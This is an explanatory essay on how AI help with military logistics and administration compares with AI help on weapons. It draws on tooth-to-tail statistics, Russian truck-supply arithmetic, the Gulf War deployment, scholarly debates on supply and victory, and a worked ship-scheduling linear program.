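# AI help with military logistics and administration compared with AI help on weapons

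## Two kinds of AI help to armed forces

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. One is to design, build and aim weapons. The other is to do the work that any very large organisation needs done, such as writing software, planning transport, buying supplies and paying people. Nobody can test an AI model for everything, so testers have to decide which of the two uses deserves more attention.

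*Uplift* is the extra ability that a person or organisation gains from an AI system, compared with the best tools they would otherwise use. An army that already has good scheduling software gains only what the AI system does better than that software, and a weapons engineer gains only what colleagues, textbooks and a search engine would not have supplied.

*General uplift* is uplift in ordinary work (coding, planning, purchasing, paperwork) that serves both military and civilian purposes. For example, clerks at a supply depot might use a model to read requests for spare parts, fill in the purchase orders and flag part numbers that do not exist. A hospital could use the same model in the same way. An older example is DART, a program that American planners used for the 1991 Gulf War. *Weapons-specific uplift* is uplift in making, acquiring or using a particular weapon. For example, an engineer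 whose missile keeps drifting off course might use a model to find the fault in its guidance code.

The two kinds of help are also hard to separate in work on computer code. A model that reads programs well can find where a program mishandles unexpected input, which a programmer needs to know to repair the program and an intruder needs to know to break in. Finding the flaw is the same work for both, so a model that is good for one will probably be good for the other. Help therefore has to be classified by task rather than by model. Help with a payroll program is general, and help with breaking into an enemy's network is weapons-specific. A request that only asks for the flaws in a program may not contain enough information to classify it.

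### How much of an army fights

General uplift would mostly help logistics and administration. *Logistics* means moving, supplying, maintaining and housing a force. *Administration* is the office work of handling its personnel, pay, purchasing, records and reports. A military *staff* is the group that plans and coordinates for a commander, and much of what it produces is orders, schedules and briefings.

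These jobs occupy most of a modern army. Soldiers call the number of people in combat roles relative to those in support roles the *tooth-to-tail ratio*, though they quote it far more often than anyone calculates it. The most careful count for the US Army is in *The Other End of the Spear* (McGrath, 2007), a study for the Army's Combat Studies Institute. McGrath worked from lists of the units present in each war. He classified each company (the smallest unit he sorted as a whole) by its main job, and broke larger units down into their parts. The headquarters and supply soldiers of an infantry battalion therefore count as "tail".

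His tail has three parts: logistics, "life support" (the people who build and run bases), and headquarters and administration. The older records do not always separate the first two, so the table below combines them.

| US Army force | Combat | Logistics and life support | Headquarters and administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1918 | 53% | 39% | 8% |
| Europe, 1945 | 39% | 45% | 16% |
| Korea, with bases in Japan, 1953 | 33% | 43% | 24% |
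| Vietnam, 1968 | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| West Germany, 1974 | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 30% | 42% | 28% |
| Iraq, soldiers only, 2005 | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Iraq, with contractors and Kuwait, 2005 | 25% | 57% | 18% |

In every case since 1945, noncombat personnel have outnumbered combat personnel, usually by about two to one. McGrath attributes the big change between the world wars to engines. An army that rides in trucks and tanks needs people to fuel and repair them, and the demand keeps growing. The M1 tank, for example, burned three times as much fuel as the M60 it replaced.

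The share of personnel in headquarters changed more than the share in logistics. An American infantry regiment of 1776 had 13 of its 733 people in its headquarters. By 1974, more than a third of the Army's positions in West Germany were in headquarters or in units that supported them. McGrath observes that headquarters grew over the century as communications improved. The trend later reversed, and by 2005 the share in Iraq was close to that of 1945.

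### What counts as a combat role

The two rows for Iraq both describe January 2005, when the Army had about 135,000 soldiers in the country, 40 percent of them in combat roles. Adding some 58,000 civilian contractors, who cooked, drove, built and repaired, lowers the combat share to 28 percent. Also adding roughly 30,000 troops at the supply base next door in Kuwait lowers it to 25 percent. The share falls because each count includes more of the supply line, while the number of fighters hardly changes (about 54,000 in the first count and 56,000 in the last). Similarly, the combat share for Korea is 42 percent when only the troops on the peninsula are counted and 33 percent when the bases in Japan are included.

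Other classification choices matter nearly as much. Counting every soldier in a fighting division as a fighter would give the American force of 1918 a combat share of 65 percent instead of 53. McGrath also counted about 240,000 of that force's engineers as combat troops, though he noted that some of them ran railways. In the extreme case, where all of them belonged in logistics, the 1918 share would fall to around 40 percent, the same as in 1945, and the drop between the wars would mostly disappear.

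Some units change category depending on their orders. McGrath's scheme counts military police as combat troops when they protect convoys in a guerrilla war, but not when they guard American prisoners awaiting trial. Commanders also borrow riflemen for kitchen or office work while the books still list them as riflemen, a practice soldiers call taking people "out of hide". McGrath could not see most of this in the documents, so the true tail is probably somewhat longer than his figures indicate.

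The popular figures are less accurate than any of these. Writers on Vietnam have often put the ratio at ten support soldiers for each fighter. McGrath found about 114,000 combat soldiers among the 324,000 soldiers there in April 1968, or slightly less than two supporters per fighter. Comparing the fighters in Vietnam with the rest of the US Army at the time gives an even higher ratio than ten to one, since they were 7 percent of the army, or one for about every thirteen other soldiers. But that comparison counts every infantryman stationed in Germany or at home as support.

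Politicians have tried to set the ratio of combat to support troops by law. In 1974 Congress, at the urging of Senator Sam Nunn, ordered the armed forces to remove 18,000 noncombat positions from Europe and allowed them to add combat positions in their place. The Army did so for its share of the cut. Many senior officers thought this left too few support troops, and in 1980 the Army's chief of staff described the force as "hollow". A high share of fighters does not make a force strong if they cannot get fuel and spare parts.

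Most of the tail in the table consists of people such as truck drivers, mechanics, medics and ammunition handlers, whose work a language model can schedule or document but cannot do. The headquarters column is closer to the work a model can do directly, but McGrath also counts bands and headquarters guards there.

### The Pentagon's back office

McGrath counted only armies in the field. In 2014 and 2015 the Defense Business Board, a panel of business people who advise the US Secretary of Defense, studied six functions across the whole Pentagon: personnel, health care management, finance, supply and logistics, purchasing, and property. It estimated that about one million people worked in these functions, counting uniformed personnel, civil servants and contractors, at a cost of roughly $134 billion a year. It saw "a clear path" to saving $125 billion over five years.

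The savings figure caused a scandal. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon buries evidence of $125 billion in bureaucratic waste*, a reprint of a Washington Post story of December 2016, alleged that senior officials had suppressed the study for fear that Congress would cut their budget. The Washington Times (2016) added that the 77-page summary had disappeared from the Pentagon's website. David Tillotson III, the department's acting deputy chief management officer, denied this before Congress. In *Statement of David Tillotson III* (2017), he said that the document had been on the board's website since January 2015 and that visitors had opened it more than 2,800 times. He also objected that $125 billion spread over five years is about 4 percent of the defence budget, not the 23 percent that the Post's presentation had implied. He thought the board had reasoned as if the Pentagon were a company,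 free to move money and people without an annual budget review or the consent of Congress.

The consulting firm McKinsey had assembled the cost baseline, which to its knowledge was the first to cover the whole department in this way. In the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *$125 Billion in Savings Ignored* (2017), McKinsey partner Scott Rutherford testified that the firm's own later estimate was lower, at $62 billion to $84 billion over five years, because it had studied the data for longer and assumed a slower pace of change. Kenneth Klepper, who led the board's study, conceded at the same hearing that neither the data nor the study was perfect, but said the savings were there "with a high degree of certainty".

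Most of this dispute is about savings, but the count of people has a weakness too. *Defense Reform* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed a later Pentagon attempt to estimate the costs of four of its business activities. It found that the department could not provide verifiable numbers for the contractors working on each activity. Many service contracts are broad, and managers track what a contractor delivers rather than how many people deliver it. The cost estimates covered only labour and information technology. The Air Force's second estimate for managing its civilian personnel was $1.1 billion a year lower than its first, a drop of more than half, only because it left out the people who handle military personnel. Since the Pentagon still had this much trouble in 2020, the board's figure of a million people is best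 read as an order of magnitude.

The Mack Institute's *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, by Andrew Stiles and Serguei Netessine of the Wharton School, divides military work into "mission functions" and "enterprise functions". It estimates that generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) could raise productivity by up to 17 percent across military and civilian functions. Seventeen percent of the million workers in the board's functions is 170,000, about half the army that the United States sent to the Gulf in 1991. That figure is the upper limit of a potential gain, and the board's functions include warehouses as well as offices. The support workforce is large enough for modest improvements to add up, but this calculation doesn't show how large the improvements will be or whether any of them would reach a battlefield.

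### Three versions of the question

"Which kind of help matters more?" can mean at least three things, and people who disagree about it may be answering different questions.

The comparison can be about which kind of help does more to change who wins wars. For that question, only the difference between the sides matters. If both armies get the same planning assistant and use it equally well, both may run better without any change in who wins. The same is true if both get the same help with missiles.

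The comparison can be about *expected harm*, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all of them. Help can add to expected harm without affecting who wins a war, or affect who wins while reducing expected harm. A nerve agent released in a city might kill thousands of people without moving a front line. Better supply might decide a war yet lower the death toll, if it lets a defender hold out or persuades an attacker not to start. Rare events weigh heavily in such sums. If some form of help raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people from one in ten thousand to two in ten thousand, it adds ten expected deaths a year, although in almost every year no such attack happens. Help that makes a long war slightly deadlier could add the same number without anyone noticing. The comparison depends on probabilities that are hard to estimate,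 and on whether one thinks that very large disasters are worse than their death tolls alone.

The comparison can also be about which kind of help is more worth testing for. A *capability evaluation* is a test of what an AI model can do. Developers and governments often use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs or whether to release it, and some developers have published rules, known as frontier safety frameworks, that tie particular capabilities to particular safeguards. A test is worth running when its result could change such a decision. A very important ability can therefore be a poor subject for a test if models are already known to have it, or if no developer could withhold it from armies without withholding it from everyone else. A less important ability may deserve a test if it is unclear whether models have it and a safeguard is ready.

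The answers may also depend on whose force it is. A large state has the long tail described above, so a small gain per person reaches many people. But it already has planning software and specialists, and uplift counts only what a model adds to them. Its weapons laboratories might learn little from a model, or might use it faster than anyone else could because they have the money and materials to act on its advice. A small state starts from a lower point in both logistics and weapons, so a model could do the work of planners or weapons engineers it never had. An *armed group*, meaning an organisation that fights but is not a state's armed force, may have no payroll office to improve and no fleet to schedule. Advice on a weapon could be more useful to such a group than to any government, or useless if the group has no workshop to build it in.

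## How far supply decides wars

An army that outruns its supplies has to stop, whatever weapons it carries. How far it can go before then can mostly be calculated. Each day it uses a certain weight of fuel, ammunition, food and spare parts. Trucks bring replacements from the nearest depot or railway station, and the farther the army has gone, the fewer trips each truck can make in a day. Beyond some distance, the trucks deliver less than the army uses, and it has to draw on what its own vehicles carry.

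The limit is easy to write as a formula. Suppose that loading and unloading take *h* hours in all, and that trucks drive at speed *v* to an army at distance *d*. A round trip then takes *h* + 2*d*/*v* hours, and in a working day of *T* hours each truck makes *T* divided by that many trips. If a fleet of *N* trucks has to deliver *D* truckloads a day, the greatest distance it can serve is

*d* = (*v*/2) × (*N* × *T*/*D* − *h*)

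More trucks or faster roads extend the reach. Heavier fighting raises *D* and shortens it.

### The trucks of a Russian army

In November 2021, three months before Russia invaded Ukraine, the US Army officer Alex Vershinin did this calculation for the Russian army in *Feeding the Bear*, an article in War on the Rocks. Vershinin, who had run supply experiments at the Army's Sustainment Battle Lab, called the calculation "simple beer math". He assumed a road speed of 45 miles per hour, an hour to load, an hour to unload and about 12 hours of hauling a day, because drivers need the rest of the day for maintenance, meals and sleep.

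On paper, a Russian field army has one supply brigade with 150 general cargo trucks, 50 trailers and 260 specialised trucks. Vershinin seems to count the cargo trucks and trailers together as 200 loads, since he says doubling the allocation would bring it to 400. The last column below multiplies his trips per day by 200.

| Distance from depot | Hours per round trip | Trips per day | Loads delivered per day |
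|---|---|---|---|
| 45 miles | 4 | 3 | 600 |
| 90 miles | 6 | 2 | 400 |
| 130 miles | 7.8 | 1 | 200 |
| 180 miles | 10 | 1 | 200 |

*Throughput* is the tonnage or number of people that a port, road or fleet can move in a given time. Here it is a third lower at 90 miles than at 45 miles, and two thirds lower at 180 miles.

Vershinin judged that the Russian army could meet its needs up to about 90 miles from its depots. According to the table, that implies a need of about 400 loads a day. With 200 trucks, the formula gives the same distance, 22.5 × (200 × 12/400 − 2) = 90 miles. With 400 trucks, it gives 225 miles, though Vershinin more cautiously estimated 180 miles for a doubled fleet.

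The army's daily supply need is the least certain number in the calculation. Vershinin found the artillery's needs easier to estimate than those of the tanks, infantry and air defence. A field army has 56 to 90 rocket launchers, and each takes a truckload to reload, so one volley from all of them uses 56 to 90 truckloads. In the battle for Grozny in Chechnya, Russian guns fired up to 4,000 shells a day, or about 50 truckloads. Doubling the daily need from 400 truckloads to 800 cuts the army's reach from 90 miles to about 22.

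Russian forces rely on trains to carry supplies to a railhead and on trucks to carry them from there. Russia had ten brigades of railway troops, which no Western army has, but only ten supply brigades for its sixteen field armies and corps. Setting up a new railhead takes one to three days, and laying a field pipeline for fuel takes three or four. Most of Europe also uses a narrower railway gauge than Russia. Vershinin concluded that the Russian army could reach Warsaw but would have to pause for supplies before capturing it. The army would also need a pause to overrun the Baltic states, and either pause would give NATO time to respond.

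### The advance on Kyiv

Vershinin had written mainly about the Baltic states and Poland, so the invasion of February 2022 was an imperfect test of his forecast. Ukraine's railways use the Russian gauge, which should have made supply easier, but the tracks run through cities, and the Russians had bypassed most of the cities instead of capturing them. In a March 2022 follow-up for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Vershinin reported that Russian columns had advanced up to 120 miles, used up the fuel and supplies they carried, and then waited several days for the supply columns to catch up.

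That distance lies between his 90-mile and 180-mile marks, and many people took it as confirmation. The historian Phillips O'Brien used Vershinin's truck figures to explain the map of Russian advances, under the words "Logistics Rule", in posts that The Bulwark reprinted. But Belarus lies less than 100 miles north of Kyiv, so the columns that came from there were near the edge of their truck range, and those figures alone do not explain why they stalled.

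Part of the explanation is that nobody guarded the roads. Vershinin was surprised that Russia's National Guard, whose wartime job is to secure occupied territory, did not immediately follow the army in. Ukrainians attacked the trucks, and after about five days the Russians stopped sending vehicles singly and formed escorted convoys, which were safer but slower. According to the formula, if waiting for escorts cuts the useful hauling day from 12 hours to 8, the reach of Vershinin's army falls from 90 miles to 45.

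Breakdowns added to the trouble. A Russian battalion group of up to 1,000 troops had on average one light and one heavy recovery vehicle. That was enough when the repair shop was nearby, but not when broken-down tanks had to be towed a hundred miles, and crews abandoned many of them.

Other analysts put more weight on the plan itself. Ti (2022), in *Russian Military Logistics*, called supply failures a leading cause of Russia's setbacks, and cited poor planning and unprotected convoys as well as shortages of food and fuel in the 60-kilometre column north of Kyiv. Schwartz, Fink and colleagues (2023), in *Russian Military Logistics in the Ukraine War*, agreed that the army had too few trucks to operate far from railways, but laid much of the blame on the campaign's scale and complexity, which would have strained a better supply service too. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute,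 asked whether anyone could have executed the invasion as planned.

Russia's chain of command also slowed its logistics. In *The role of logistics in Russia's setback in Ukraine* (Svensson, 2022), Per Skoglund of the Swedish Defence University said that the hierarchical command affected logistics more than the fighting did. He described a case in which people on the spot did not know what to do and lost time asking the General Staff. All of these accounts are subject to a warning from Skoglund, Listou and Ekström (2022) that both sides in a war shape the news to suit themselves and that outsiders will not see the archives for a long time.

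Ukrainian resistance also contributed to the Russian failure, independently of supply. The offensive around Kharkiv failed immediately, even though it was close to the Russian border and Russian depots. In March, Vershinin thought the supply problems were unlikely to be fatal and expected that the Russians could advance another 90 to 120 miles once the railways were working. Instead, they left the Kyiv region a few weeks later. Supply trouble slowed the advance and made it more vulnerable, but nobody has shown that a well-supplied Russian army would have taken the city.

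### Twenty tons per person

The 1991 Gulf War is the usual example of supply done well. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States moved an army to Saudi Arabia, about 7,000 miles by air from its East Coast and 9,000 by sea. The official history, by Matthews and Holt (1995), in *So Many, So Much, So Far, So Fast*, gives totals up to 10 March 1991:

| | By air | By sea | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
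| Passengers | 500,720 | 2,758 | 503,478 |
| Dry cargo (short tons) | 543,548 | 3,048,532 | about 3.6 million |
| Fuel and lubricants (short tons) | very little | about 6.1 million | about 6.1 million |

(A short ton is 2,000 pounds. A later history by USTRANSCOM, the US military's transport command, gives 3.7 million tons of dry cargo.)

The cargo came to a little over 19 tons per passenger, and Matthews and Holt advised planners to count on about 20. Nearly two thirds of the cargo's weight was fuel. The figure covers about seven months of supplies as well as the equipment the troops brought, so a longer war would need more per person.

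Aircraft carried 99 percent of the people but less than 6 percent of the cargo. Ships carried most of the cargo, much of it late in the buildup. They delivered about 250,000 tons of dry cargo in August and about 880,000 tons in January, the month the war began.

Reaching port was only the first stage of supply in the Gulf War. Inside Saudi Arabia, the supply command under General William Pagonis arranged 52 million miles of driving and handled 170,000 vehicles, 12,000 of them armoured, according to Defense Media Network's *Gulf War Logistics Marvels Made the Left Hook Work*.

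The Americans were lucky in several ways, as Matthews and Holt acknowledge. The Suez Canal was open and nobody attacked the ships. Saudi Arabia had modern ports and airfields, and it supplied food, water and fuel. Above all, Iraq did not continue south, so the Americans had 161 days before they attacked.

American forces had needed the time to deploy. In July 1990, just before Iraq invaded Kuwait, American commanders rehearsed a war with Iraq in an exercise called Internal Look. The troops in the simulation held the main Saudi oil facilities, but nearly half of the airborne forces became casualties. Transport planners judged the draft war plan "not transportation feasible", meaning that they could not deliver the required forces in the time allowed, mainly because they had too few ships.

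### What historians make of supply

The best-known book on the subject is *Supplying War* (1977), in which the Israeli historian Martin van Creveld studied campaigns from the seventeenth century to 1944. He argued that until 1914 armies mostly lived off the country they marched through, even after railways arrived. Horses were a large part of the reason. *Supplying War by Martin van Creveld* (2018), a review of the book, cites his estimate that an army of Louis XIV needed about 980,000 pounds of food and fodder a day, of which only 120,000 pounds fed the men. No wagon train could haul so much fodder very far, because the wagon horses had to eat too. An army had to keep moving to find new fields, because it soon stripped bare any district where it stopped.

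Engines and modern artillery made armies depend more on supplies they could not take locally. The review *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's "Supplying War"* explains that the German armies that invaded France in 1914 and the Soviet Union in 1941 still took most of their food locally. But they could not forage for shells, fuel or spare parts, which became harder to get the further they went from their railways.

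Van Creveld thought supply was central to war but had a low opinion of supply planners. In "War of the accountants", his chapter on the 1944 campaign in France, he argued that the Allied planners had been far too cautious and that the armies did well when their commanders went further than the timetables allowed.

The American historian Lynn (1993), van Creveld's most prominent critic, objected in *Feeding Mars* that "living off the land" lumps together very different practices, from plunder to orderly purchases from contractors and local markets, some of which require a good deal of administration. He was harshest about van Creveld's numbers, arguing that soldiers ate bread and the villages along a route did not have enough ovens to bake for an army, so the army had to draw bread from stores prepared in advance. If Lynn is right, organised supply mattered long before 1914, and van Creveld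 counted the grain in the fields but missed the tighter limit on how much could be baked into bread.

Thomas Kane made a broader claim in *Military Logistics and Strategic Performance* (2001). He called logistics the arbiter of strategic opportunity, meaning that it determines which operations a commander can choose from. This is weaker than it may sound, because the commander may still choose badly, and an army with many options can still lose. Kane drew on case studies, mainly from the Second World War and the Cold War. The Gulf deployment fits his description well, since the American build-up opened an option that had not existed in August.

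In *How the War Was Won* (2015), Phillips O'Brien used production and loss records from the Second World War to argue that the famous land battles destroyed only a small share of the equipment Germany and Japan built. Even at Kursk, the 1943 tank battle, Germany lost only a modest part of a year's tank output. In his view, Allied air and sea power did more damage by keeping equipment from reaching the battlefield. Bombing kept factories from making it, submarines sank it in transit, and aircraft crashed on the way to the front when training and fuel were short. His critics reply that the Red Army caused most German military deaths, and that trained soldiers are also hard to replace.

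O'Brien's reasoning applies to long wars, in which each side's stock of equipment grows by what it produces and shrinks by what it loses. *Economic Sustainment in Attritional Warfare*, an article on the war in Ukraine, models this balance formally. It is difficult to forecast a war from this balance. The RAND researchers thought that under sanctions Russia could not make enough materiel to keep its army in the field, but Russia kept a large army there for years afterwards.

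Stephen Biddle made the strongest case for the opposing view in *Military Power* (2004), arguing that how a force fights matters more than how much materiel it has. Since about 1918, he said, firepower has been so deadly that troops survive only by using what he called the "modern system". Attackers spread out, use cover, and advance in small groups while supporting fire keeps the enemy pinned down. Defenders position themselves in depth and hold back reserves. An army that masters these methods can blunt a much larger force, but good supply won't spare an army from terrible losses if it hasn't mastered them.

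Biddle tested this with statistics, computer simulations, and case studies of two offensives, in 1918 and 1944, and of the 1991 Gulf War. In his account, Iraqi mistakes played a large role in the Gulf War. Iraqi units dug poor positions and posted too few lookouts, and American technology made the consequences of these errors severe. On this account, the ten million tons put the Americans in a position to fight but did not cause the lopsided casualties.

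Supply and skill may be less opposed than this debate suggests. Biddle's methods need ammunition for covering fire and fuel for the reserves, and skill doesn't help a tank crew that has run out of fuel and abandoned its tank. Biddle's argument is still a serious objection to any claim that supply generally *decides* wars, because it implies that two equally supplied armies can get very different results.

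### Counting battles

Most statistics on past fighting measure supply only indirectly. The simplest measure of strength is the number of troops. In *On the Production of Victory*, Rotte and Schmidt (2002) analysed battles from 1600 to 1973, treating victory as an output and troops, leadership, morale and surprise as some of the inputs. They found that superior numbers remained crucial throughout, despite new technology, and that leadership, morale and surprise also remained important.

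By contrast, the Dupuy Institute, which compiles data on historical battles, has reported that the ratio of forces was not a good predictor of who won in two other collections of engagements, one of them from the Second World War.

Commanders choose their battles, and a weaker side usually attacks only if it has some other advantage, such as surprise or better ground. Data on battles therefore make greater numbers look less useful than they are. The political scientist Michael Beckley made a similar point about whole wars. The side with fewer resources has won about half of modern wars, but weak states tend to give in before the fighting starts unless they are unusually determined.

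Beckley proposed a different measure in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (2010). He measured performance in 381 battles fought since 1900 by dividing the attacker's casualties by the defender's. His main explanatory variable was the attacker's share of the two sides' combined income per person. He controlled for the numbers of troops, tanks, guns and aircraft, and for education, religion, democracy and recent coups.

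Beckley found that armies from richer countries did better, soldier for soldier, and the effect was significant at the 1 percent level. When he controlled for income, the effect of education disappeared, along with most of the apparent effects of culture. Military spending per soldier also stopped mattering once he included the other variables. The finding is fairly robust, but it lost significance when he measured development by energy use or steel production and included the culture variables.

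Beckley's explanation is partly about supply. Poor countries can buy tanks, but they may lack the spare parts and mechanics to keep them running. He also argued that rich economies produce good managers and analysts, who benefit their armies. His income variable could therefore reflect better planning as well as better tanks and more training, and his regressions can't separate the three.

The economic historian Mark Harrison found something similar when he compared how far countries mobilised their economies for the two world wars. Their level of development explained most of the variation. This puzzled him because it seemed to leave so little room for the preparation, leadership and organisation that fill narrative histories. The result also counts against the hope that better staff work will win wars.

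Rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways, so these correlations may not be causal. Federle, Rohner and Schularick (2025), in *Who Wins Wars?*, used commodity prices to try to get around this problem. If the world price of oil jumps, an oil exporter becomes richer for reasons that have little to do with how well it is governed. They studied 742 disputes between pairs of countries from 1977 to 2013. When one side gained a windfall worth 10 percentage points of its GDP relative to the other, its chance of winning rather than drawing rose by 3.2 percentage points.

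Only about a tenth of each windfall went into military spending. If money helps only through that spending, then raising military spending by 10 percentage points of GDP, an enormous increase, would raise the chance of winning by 32 points, ten times the effect of a windfall of the same size. Only 1.4 percent of the disputes, about ten, were full wars with at least 1,000 combat deaths. The rest were lesser uses or threats of force, so the study is better evidence about who prevails in confrontations than about who wins long wars.

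Oil money can also weaken a state in war. *Why Energy-Dependent States Lose Wars*, a paper from IGCC, a University of California institute, examined more than 200 battles between 1970 and 2020. States that depended on oil and gas income suffered more casualties than their opponents, even when they were richer and spent more per soldier. Weak manufacturing accounted for at least 70 percent of the relationship between dependence and casualties. A sudden windfall still pays for weapons in the short term, but decades of dependence leave a country with few factories and skilled workers.

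In *State Capacity*, Gennaioli and Voth (2015) studied 374 battles from early modern Europe and found evidence that finance became more important to victory as military technology changed. Neither they nor Federle and colleagues set out to measure how well staffs planned. Their results give good reason to think that resources help win wars, but provide very little evidence about how much a side would gain from better planning.

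### Capacity and planning

Even if an army could not have won without its supplies, better supply planning might not have changed the result. Supply depends on both *capacity*, the ships, trucks, ports, shells and people that a force has, and *planning*, the decisions about how to use them. AI systems help first with planning. For example, a model can assign trucks to routes in seconds, but this does not increase the number of trucks.

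A force with chaotic paperwork has more to gain from better planning than a well-run one, because it wastes more of its capacity. If a fifth of all loads go to the wrong unit or contain the wrong parts, perfect planning would raise useful deliveries by a quarter. If only a twentieth go wrong, it would raise them by about 5 percent.

If Vershinin's army wasted a fifth of its loads, its reach would be 63 miles instead of 90, so eliminating the waste would add 27 miles. Better organised depots that cut loading and unloading from two hours to one would add about 22 more. These gains are substantial, but no schedule would extend the army's reach to the 225 miles that the formula gives for twice as many trucks.

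Extra deliveries also won't affect the outcome if the army is short of something else, such as trained infantry or safe roads. Such bottlenecks can cancel out savings made almost anywhere in a force. In the advance on Kyiv, a scheduling program could have coordinated fuel deliveries and perhaps prevented some of the traffic jam, but it could not have made the National Guard turn up. Faster planning would also have been little use to officers who had to wait for the General Staff's permission to change plans.

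A clearer example of planning making a difference comes from the Gulf War, when the US Army's VII Corps moved from Germany to Saudi Arabia without a prepared plan. According to Hamilton's Army staff college thesis, *The VII Corps Deployment to Saudi Arabia*, the corps at first gave little weight to transport planning. As the move faltered, the commander of the US Army in Europe told his own headquarters to take over planning and management. Aircraft also sometimes flew to the wrong place or had no load waiting, the kind of problem that planning programs such as DART addressed.

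Better planning would have saved time and money in these cases, but it is much less clear whether it would have affected the war, because Iraq was waiting. A two-week delay in December 1990 would have been embarrassing, but the same delay in August, if Iraqi tanks had been moving down the Saudi coast, might have lost the ports that everything else had to come through. The value of faster planning depends heavily on whether the enemy leaves time to spare.

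The distinction between capacity and planning also depends on the time scale. Once a war begins, the number of trucks is more or less fixed for months, but governments decided years earlier how many to buy. Vershinin thought that Russia had built its army to fight near its own borders, so its shortage of trucks resulted from planning for a different war. AI help with long-range planning could therefore eventually add capacity, if governments act on the plans and pay for them.

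Planning can also help by showing that an operation will not work. In July 1990, the American transport staff found that the ships could not deliver the force in time. But such a warning helps only if decision-makers act on it. Three months before Russia invaded Ukraine, Vershinin published the limits of Russia's truck fleet, using simple arithmetic and a reference book on the world's armed forces. The Russian General Staff had much better data about its own trucks, but the invasion went ahead.

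## Military planning as a computing problem

Vershinin's calculation had one depot, one road and one fleet of trucks. In an overseas deployment, thousands of loads compete for the same ships, aircraft and ports, and holding one load back may let another arrive on time. Planners must decide which load goes in which vehicle, through which port and on what day. Finding a good schedule is much harder than checking whether a finished one fits the available capacity, which takes only arithmetic, because there are so many possible schedules.

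### The deployment database

American planners list the loads in a *deployment database*, officially the "time-phased force and deployment data" or TPFDD. DART's users worked with these databases. According to the official definition, reprinted in *time-phased force and deployment data* on the Estonian language portal Sõnaveeb, the database covers units already in place, units that have to move, their order of arrival and their routes. It also includes estimates of how many people and supplies will travel separately from the units, and how much shared transport the plan needs.

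An order of June 2026, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Force Deployment Planning and Execution* (2026), describes how an entry develops. It starts as a need for some kind of force, with a "force requirement number". When planners choose a real unit to meet the need, they add that unit's identification code, and the entry becomes a "unit line number". The main fields look roughly like this, with invented values:

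| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | Equipment of an armoured brigade |
| Origin | The brigade's home base |
| Port of embarkation | The port where the ships load |
| Port of debarkation | North, or South as an alternative |
| Destination | A camp inland |
| Cargo | 24,000 tons, by sea |
| Earliest arrival at port | Day 14 |
| Latest arrival at port | Day 20 |
| Required at destination | Day 25 |

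A real brigade would need many entries, with its cargo broken down in far more detail. Transport planners have to deliver within the window between the earliest and latest arrival dates. The Marine Corps prefers windows of three days for aircraft, five for land transport and seven for ships, counting the first day.

Early in planning, the list uses typical weights for each type of unit, which the actual unit later replaces with its own. Before anyone schedules a ship or aircraft, the unit has to correct any "fatal errors" in its entry and report any hazardous cargo, and several headquarters then check the entry in turn. Much of the work of deployment planning is keeping this list correct.

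### A linear program with three ships

Given the list, one can write the scheduling problem as a *linear program*. In the standard form given in *George B. Dantzig* (Cottle, 2024), the task is to find nonnegative numbers *x* that minimize a weighted sum *cx*, called the *objective*, while satisfying a set of linear equations *Ax* = *b*, called the *constraints*. Upper limits such as "at most 10,000 tons" fit the same form if one adds a variable for the unused capacity.

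For a deployment by sea, let *x*(*i*, *s*, *p*) be the tons of load *i* that ship *s* carries to port *p*. Let *L*(*i*, *s*, *p*) be the number of days by which that load would miss its latest arrival date, or zero if it would be on time. The planner wants to minimise

Σ *L*(*i*, *s*, *p*) × *x*(*i*, *s*, *p*), summed over all loads, ships and ports,

subject to these constraints:

- for each load, the tons shipped add up to the weight of the load
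- for each ship, the tons aboard do not exceed its capacity
- for each port, the tons arriving do not exceed what it can unload in the period
- *x*(*i*, *s*, *p*) = 0 if the ship would arrive before the load's earliest date
- no *x* is negative.

The objective is measured in ton-days, so 1,000 tons arriving two days late count as 2,000 ton-days. Planners can multiply the lateness of urgent loads by a larger factor.

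Suppose the brigade's 24,000 tons can travel on three ships that hold 10,000 tons each. North can unload 10,000 tons in the period and South 20,000. The ships would arrive as follows:

| Ship | At North | At South |
|---|---|---|
| A | Day 18, on time | Day 22, 2 days late |
| B | Day 20, on time | Day 23, 3 days late |
| C | Day 24, 4 days late | Day 25, 5 days late |

The obvious plan gives the better port to the first ship. A takes a full load to North, B takes a full load to South, and C takes the remaining 4,000 tons to South. The total is 0 + 30,000 + 20,000 = 50,000 ton-days.

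Swapping A and B is better. B is then on time, A is two days late with 10,000 tons, and the total falls to 40,000. No plan can beat this. A and B should both be full, because anything on C arrives later than it would on A or B. Using North saves B three days, A two and C one, so B should use it.

If an attack closes North, the program has no solution, because South cannot unload 24,000 tons. The transport staff found the same problem on a larger scale in July 1990, when they judged the Gulf plan "not transportation feasible". The planner then has to relax a constraint, and might let leftover cargo follow in a later convoy that arrives on day 30, ten days late. The best plan now fills South with the loads of A and B, leaves C at home and holds 4,000 tons for the later convoy. Lateness rises to 20,000 + 30,000 + 40,000 = 90,000 ton-days.

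The solution also shows how much extra capacity would help. With both ports open, room for one more ton at North would save two ton-days, and more room at South would save nothing. With North closed, room for one more ton at South would save five ton-days, but another ship like C would not help.

Real problems are larger and more complicated. A thousand loads, a hundred ships and ten ports give a million variables. A linear program may also split a ship's cargo between two ports and ignore the extra sailing time. That doesn't happen in this example, but to rule it out in general, planners have to add yes-or-no variables, which usually make the problem harder to solve.

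### Dantzig and Project SCOOP

The American mathematician George Dantzig developed this approach for the US Air Force. He wanted a university post after finishing his doctorate in 1946, but Berkeley offered him $1,400 a year and the Air Force $5,900, according to INFORMS News' *Air Force Salutes Project SCOOP* (2007). As Dantzig recalled in *Linear Programming* (2002), his Pentagon colleagues challenged him to "mechanize" planning, that is, to find a faster way to calculate a schedule of deployment, training and supply. They had desk calculators and punch-card machines, but no electronic computers.

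"Programming" in this period meant planning, not writing computer code. Klein, a historian of economics, quotes a 1949 paper in which Dantzig and his colleague Marshall Wood defined it as "the construction of a schedule of actions" that takes an organisation from one state to another. The Air Force set up a task force for this work in June 1947 and later named it Project SCOOP, for Scientific Computation of Optimum Programs.

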